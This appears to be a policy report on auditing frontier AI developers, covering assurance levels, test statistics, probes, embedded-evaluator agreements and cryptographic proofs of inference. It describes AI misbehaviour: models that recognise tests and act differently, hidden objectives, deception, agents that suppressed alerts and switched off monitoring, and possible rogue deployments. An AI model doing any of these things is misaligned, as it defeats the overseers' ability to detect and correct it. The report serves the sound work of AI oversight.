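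| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box; a few internal documents about one system | Gray-box; detailed safety documents, samples of training logs, compute records, staff in several teams | White-box, for all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Full access for several audit teams, with inspections at short notice |
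| Methods | Private tests; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for deliberate underperformance; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Continuous monitoring of models and compute; review of major decisions as they happen | Independent checks by each team; tamper-evident records; rewards for whistleblowers |
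| Can find | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |
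| Ready (January 2026 estimate) | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

In setting dates for the two highest levels, Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

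AAL-2 already goes well beyond AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that AEF-1 doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

The most important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because only auditors at the two higher levels look for deliberate deception as well as mistakes. At the two lower levels, they assume that the company isn't trying to fool them. An AAL-2 auditor, for example, can check whether the company's records of how it used its chips make sense, but will probably not notice if the company left a training run out of them.

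An AAL-3 auditor can compare a company's declared jobs with the total work its chips could have done. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its declared jobs account for 92% of their time over 90 days. The remaining 8% is equivalent to 8,000 chips running for the whole period. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they could have done about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to train an undisclosed model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips may have been idle or broken, but the auditor can now ask the company to explain the gap. This comparison is only as reliable as the measurements it uses, so the higher levels also rely on cryptographic and hardware checks.

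Financial auditors draw a similar distinction between error and fraud, which the public often misses. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in which people believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors see their job as narrower. An AI company that advertises a favourable AAL-1 audit could easily create the same misunderstanding.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

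At every level, much of the evidence comes from running a model many times and counting its failures. Suppose an auditor makes 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

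If a model passes all 3,000 trials, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails at most 0.1% of the time. At any higher rate, the auditor would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But a rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

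The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If the auditor made only 30 requests and reworded each of them 100 times, the results might be worth little more than 30 trials, for which the bound is nearly 10%. Criminals keep trying requests until one works and then reuse it, so their requests aren't a random sample. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a related argument Anthropic made in November 2026, that refusal rates on single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

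Above all, the bound holds only if the model acts in tests as it does in use. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. It then fails in tests at only (1 − r) times its real rate, so the bound on real failures becomes:

3 / (3000 × (1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises 99%, the bound rises to 10%. If it recognises all of them, the 3,000 clean results provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

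### Models that recognise tests

Current models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1). The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Claude Fable 5 and Astra, scored highest.

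These scores can't be used as r in the formula above, because the models were answering a direct question. A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider whether it is in one while working on a task. Other evidence suggests that models sometimes recognize tests without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements of a model's internals that showed signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a popular coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

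Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of being tested shifted its safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Declining seems right, since a good result would have been very hard to interpret.

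### The case against relying on behaviour

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments now want evidence that certain things are absent, such as hidden objectives, and that behavioural tests cannot provide it. A model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that tests can show that a model has an ability, since one success is enough, and can put useful bounds on how biased or unreliable it is.

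Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor is 90% confident that a model has no harmful objective. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it has one that testing will reveal, and a 5% chance that it has one and will hide it. If the model passes a long series of tests, she can rule out an objective that testing would reveal, which reduces the total risk from 10% to 5.3%. The remaining risk is entirely that the model is hiding a harmful objective, which is now slightly more likely than before. More tests of the same sort won't reduce this risk, because the model would pass them whether it had no harmful objective or was hiding one.

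Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the inference drawn from it, though the claim may still be true. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents for an "audit gap", the difference between the access that the required evidence depends on and the access that outside evaluators usually get. Each of the seven documents they discuss most closely had this gap for at least one of its claims, and California's SB 53 received their worst rating.

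That rating seems harsh, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings rest partly on judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text. Their warning is still useful to people who read the published assessments, because a company can meet its legal duty with test results that look like proof that a model has no hidden objectives.

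Supporters of behavioural testing reply that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what they can do, whereas frontier AI has no comparable limits. Another reply is that a company can design controls that keep harm low even if its model has bad objectives. Seth and Sankarapu say this answers a different question. They are right, but that question may be a better one for an auditor, because permissions, monitors and emergency procedures are much easier to inspect than an objective.

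### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to add evidence from inside the model, starting with a voluntary pilot. Evaluators would use probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read some property from the model's activations. They would also alter internal components to see which ones the behaviour depends on, and compare the model before and after safety training. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments that alter components are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests is still out of reach for the largest models.

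Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it replaces one weak form of evidence with another, since a probe may detect something that accompanies deception rather than deception itself. They hope that agreement between three different methods will be more convincing than any one of them. If it isn't, they say, governments should stop asking for claims that nobody can support.

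Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much internal access helps with different tasks. They trained probes to act as auditors and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. When the task was to measure whether a small classifier treated two groups differently, the outputs alone were nearly enough, and extra queries helped more than internal access.

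The second task was to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A probe with access only to the final prediction did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it made. Internal access raised the average AUROC to about 0.7, which is still far from reliable.

In the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four language models. Access to a single internal layer made a large difference. A probe with that access and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with no internal access and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. Access to more layers added very little on average, so partial access gave most of the benefit of full access.

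But the probes had learned to detect one kind of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and only 0.67 on others. When a model under pressure chose a different answer than it normally would, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Seth and Sankarapu's pilot would require a probe to score at least 0.95 on scenarios it hadn't seen before. A probe could meet that standard and still miss an unfamiliar form of deception, unless the new scenarios were very different from its training data.

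### Records, interviews and monitoring

Auditors can also learn about a model by examining how the company trained it. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Training records can show whether the company rewarded the behaviour in question or trained the model on the tests it later passed.

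Interviews help the auditor find out whether staff follow the written rules and whether anyone felt pressure to approve a release. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. The article also reports that Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, which would make such investigations much easier.

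Continuous monitoring partly avoids the problem of models recognizing tests, because it covers the model's real work. It also supplies far more data. If a monitor catches half of all failures and finds none in a million independent uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about six in a million. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, and a capable model may learn to evade the monitor. OpenAI's internal agents were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, so an auditor would also need to check that the monitor kept working.

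Auditors can also use monitoring to learn when their findings no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and security once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as releases and incidents as they occur, and using software to track things that change daily, such as filters and access to tools. Each conclusion would apply only under stated conditions and lapse or drop to a lower level if the company changed one of them. This would catch much configuration drift, but evaluators haven't yet agreed on how large a change should invalidate an audit.

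## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish?

Outside evaluators of frontier AI mostly work by invitation. They see what a developer agrees to show them and publish on terms the developer has accepted. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is unusually informative about these arrangements because METR described its terms in detail and admitted that they had influenced its work.

### A pilot with four companies

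Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

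METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. In a public report on all four, METR concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring.

No participant could veto the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies could, however, redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it concedes was a subjective judgement, so it did not note the removal of some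 interesting supporting details.

A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Since the private reports came first, a company could presumably have read METR's assessment and then withdrawn. Readers therefore can't know whether any company besides the four that stayed started the pilot and left.

Suppose half of all developers join an exercise like this, and safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to join. Suppose also that a third of developers would get a bad private report, and that half of the participants that get one leave. If METR announced every exit, readers would know that any company that left had received a bad report. If exits are silent, a company that left looks the same as one that never joined. The chance that an absent company would have got a bad report is then 43%, not much higher than the 33%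 for all developers. The list of participants also makes the industry look safer than it is, because only 20% of the companies on it have bad reports.

The option to leave may have helped persuade four competitors to join, and METR still published an uncomfortable conclusion about all of them. Leaving silently would also protect a company less if METR repeated the exercise, as it tentatively planned to do in late 2026, because readers would notice if a company on the first list was missing from the second.

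METR said it agreed to these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so customers and regulators would have learned little about which of the four had the best or worst controls.

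### Six days at OpenAI

The same pressures affected the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion that summer. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had arranged to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, the investigation grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

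The three investigators had six days, or at most 18 working days between them, to examine an attack involving about 700 agents. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though they acknowledged that these AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

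OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Their concern was reasonable, since no law required OpenAI to admit them, but it gave OpenAI some influence over the report even where OpenAI had no right to demand a change.

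Longer visits have produced more specific findings. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The promise of employee-level access

Before the autumn of 2026, most outside evaluators tested a model remotely or asked the company questions about it, so they had to know what to ask for. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, as it explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

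On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and letting them publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluation, responded within a week with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics. The letter has five conditions:

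- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies can redact only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
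- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding they won't lose by reaching them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees, except where customers' and other third parties' sensitive data need protection.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions for evaluations, as an example of terms that could become standard. It counts METR's Frontier Risk Report among the early uses of AEF-1. That report came from a pilot with silent exits and unannounced redactions, so using AEF-1 doesn't guarantee that an evaluation meets all five conditions in the letter. The standard is still useful for recording what an evaluator was and wasn't allowed to do.

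The White House accord of 29 September did not explain how independent evaluation should work, so the companies had to negotiate that privately with the evaluators. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

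Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and was only redacting confidential information, as it normally did. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

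Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with an employee's access would be a more attractive target. A company can protect its secrets by putting an observer in the room, but an engineer is much less likely to tell an evaluator that her manager ignored a warning if someone from the company is taking notes.

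### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing a chapter of the next. Anthropic will then consider expanding SecureBio's rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November.

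| Arrangement | Access | Publication and other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (includes SecureBio) | Information for a narrow investigation; SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object in public |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR, six people) | Company laptops, office space and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Similar to tier 2; customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits |
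| OpenAI and Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Code, data, training results and model checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI can redact evidence and chooses which staff Apollo may interview; Apollo can describe the limits |
| OpenAI and Transluce (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models; Transluce can describe the limits |
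| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals, including during training runs | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

The four evaluators at OpenAI have different tasks. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in one very large training run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitors again. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models to help OpenAI debug them and improve their alignment.

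METR is much freer at Anthropic than any of the four are at OpenAI. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo may interview only employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

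Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. The rule is defensible because one employee may be mistaken. But interviews are most valuable for learning what nobody wrote down, such as whether a manager pressed the safety team to approve a launch, and this is the hardest information to establish without the company's help.

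If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right and will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its findings, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. At Anthropic, METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing the hidden text. These rights let evaluators make withholding visible, which they would not do by leaving silently. Readers still won't know what the company withheld, but they can hold the refusal against it, which gives the company a reason not to refuse.

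Redaction could still remove much of the evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material that supports Apollo's conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI has promised not to do so merely because the information would make it look bad, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had kept that promise.

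Transluce faces the strictest limit on subject matter. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Outsiders know the least about those models, so the public will miss some of the most useful findings. The complete report will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to that committee.

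### Does this keep Altman's promise?

Transluce describes its access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity two months earlier, publicly asking for more access than Transluce then got.

Other researchers made the same complaint. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees. She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator with access to those messages could search for complaints about a monitor without first knowing which engineer to ask.

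OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request an official statement about something they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which may be true but isn't what Altman promised in September.

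Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what it covers. This criticism is strongest where OpenAI limits the questions. Apollo can reach a damning conclusion about any of its four agreed claims, but a problem outside them may never come up. The criticism applies less strongly to Anthropic, which also chose its own evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

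In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a kinder view. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks it broke Altman's earlier pledge. Both judgements seem right. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with broader access in early 2027, which will show whether OpenAI means to close the gap.

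A small team may not be able to make full use of even generous access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six METR researchers are too few to audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in larger teams with decades of established practice. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. If the six researchers did nothing but read these, at 20 each per working day, they would get through 600 a week, or 0.6%. They will have to rely on samples and on AI tools, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

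### Money and dependence

Payment is a less obvious problem here than in ordinary auditing. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though AI companies have given it free access and tokens, the units in which they charge for model use. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from Anthropic or OpenAI. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace.

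Goodfire is a harder case. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's. Goodfire may help OpenAI find real faults in its models, but an organisation whose main audience is the company's own researchers does a different job from an auditor.

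METR's account of its own pilot shows that an evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. The evaluator needs access, and the company can invite someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. A researcher who hopes to work at a frontier developer one day also has a reason not to antagonise it, even if donors pay her current salary.

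### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat faced a much cruder version of this conflict. The state required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited each year by a certified private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state regulator over two years, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left another 240 under the old one.

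Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated the readings at a random sample of the plants, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The researchers also had readings repeated at plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

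Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the main air pollutant, but the repeat readings put the true figure at 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors picked numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to choosing more honest auditors.

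Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is better evidence than the falls in reported emissions under the US Toxics Release Inventory, because the researchers measured pollution independently and had a randomly chosen comparison group.

The reforms came largely as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. It does suggest that certifying auditors isn't enough, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified. Banning fees that depend on the result, as Illinois does in its frontier AI law, is probably not enough either. An auditor who expects the plant to choose its auditor again next year has a reason to please it, even if this year's fee is fixed.

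Nobody has accused METR, Apollo or Transluce of inventing results, and the pressures METR describes concern which redactions to contest and which unflattering claims to leave out. AI evaluations are also harder to back-check than measurements of a chimney's emissions. A second engineer can measure the same pollutant against the same limit, while two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. But another organisation could repeat much of an AI audit by rerunning a sample of the tests, recounting the log entries, or checking whether the redactions were as minor as the first evaluator had been told.

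Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations are qualified to inspect a frontier developer and some specialise in one kind of risk. Developers would also object to giving their most sensitive systems to an evaluator they hadn't chosen. A public body could let them reject individuals on security grounds but not choose the organisation. Companies could pay into a common fund, which would also protect evaluators from retaliation, as the Forum wants.

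### Licences and registers in California

Two California bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, take different approaches to deciding who may audit AI. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. Applicants would have had to submit a plan explaining how they would assess developers, what standards they would apply and how they would remain independent. A licensed organisation could have certified developers that met its standards. The attorney general could have withdrawn an organisation's licence if it didn't follow its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete.

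Developers had a strong incentive to take part, because certification would have given them a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That also gave them a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. If developers could choose among several licensed organisations, each organisation would have a reason to require slightly less than its competitors. The attorney general could punish an organisation that became too lax, but might not notice until a certified model had hurt someone.

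AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, run by the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors would have to enrol before carrying out audits required by state law, and the public could report enrolled auditors for misconduct. The register would help developers and regulators find auditors and learn about past complaints. Enrolment would involve less scrutiny than the licence in SB 813, because auditors wouldn't need the state to approve a detailed plan for judging AI companies.

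Both bills would make it easier to identify a bad auditor, and SB 813 would also make it easier to exclude one. Neither adopts Gujarat's most distinctive reforms, which took the choice of auditor away from the audited company and paid auditors from a common fund.

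## Can a claim be checked without revealing secrets?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. States have long had a similar worry about weapons inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this worry is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

In their model, an agreement requires monitoring that deters cheating without giving the inspecting side too large a military advantage. An inspection to confirm that a base contains no banned weapons, for example, may also reveal how best to attack it. If every inspection thorough enough to detect cheating reveals too much, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one.

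Suppose a state could run a secret weapons programme at a cost of 1 a year. The programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in any year, and success would be worth 30 more to the state than getting caught. A year of cheating then brings an average gain of 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2. But the state would lose the benefits of the agreement, worth 5, if the programme succeeded (because everyone would then see the weapons) or if the other side detected it first. Leaving out any discount for future gains, and writing τ for the yearly chance of detection, the agreement deters cheating if:

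5 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 2, which gives τ ≥ 1/3

If satellites and spies detect a state's secret programmes only 20% of the time, its rival will want inspectors. But if inspections thorough enough to raise the detection rate to one third would also show the rival where to aim its missiles, the inspected state may be safer with no agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered only large warships, whose construction other states could check through espionage. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

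The trade-off between verification and secrecy could be severe for frontier AI, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has taken the product itself. Researchers have tried to reduce this trade-off with methods for answering one narrow question about a model while revealing as little else as possible.

### Publishing a digest of the weights

The simplest method is a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing a single number in the file changes the digest, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to find a second file that produces the same digest. A developer can therefore publish the digest of its weights before an audit without revealing the weights. If an inspector later computes the digest of the file on the developer's servers and gets a different result, the developer has changed the model.

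Developers can also commit to a file in a way that lets others check small parts of it. They split the file into blocks, compute a digest for each block, and combine the digests in pairs until only one is left. With about a million blocks, a developer needs to supply only 20 other digests to show that a block belongs to the file.

Outsiders can't learn what a model does from its digest. Customers also can't use the digest alone to check which model answered them, because they never see the file on the server.

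### Proving what a hidden model did

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model's output came from the weights in the developer's published commitment. The developer first expresses the model's calculation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. It runs the model, then commits to the intermediate results as well as the weights. To prove that the equations hold, the developer answers random questions about these numbers. If any equation were broken, at least one answer would almost certainly be wrong. The developer adds random numbers so that the answers don't reveal the weights. In practice, developers usually derive the questions from the commitments, so they can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

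Random tests let a verifier check a calculation with much less computation than repeating it would take. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives the table C. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes about 10^12 multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use related methods on tables that the verifier never sees.

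In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the proof. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its average speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove the same number.

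*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a model produced an entire reply, including the random choices it made between possible words and the point at which it stopped. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the score that a hidden model gets on an auditor's test. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor reveals the questions, so it can't train that model to pass them. But the auditor will need new questions for the next model, because the developer has seen the old ones.

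| System | Largest model tested | Time to produce a proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip; roughly 70 to 95 times the chip time of ordinary prompt processing | 17 seconds; 19 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times ordinary computation across its tests | 19 seconds; 135 MiB for a 4,096-token request |
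| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, adding up the operations tested | Under half a second for 512 tokens |

These computing demands are low enough for an occasional audit but high for everyday service. By FlashProve's figures, proving one request in a hundred would add 70 to 95% to the computing a company uses to process prompts. The figures for zkLLMPoT come from benchmarks of individual operations, so a complete audit could take longer.

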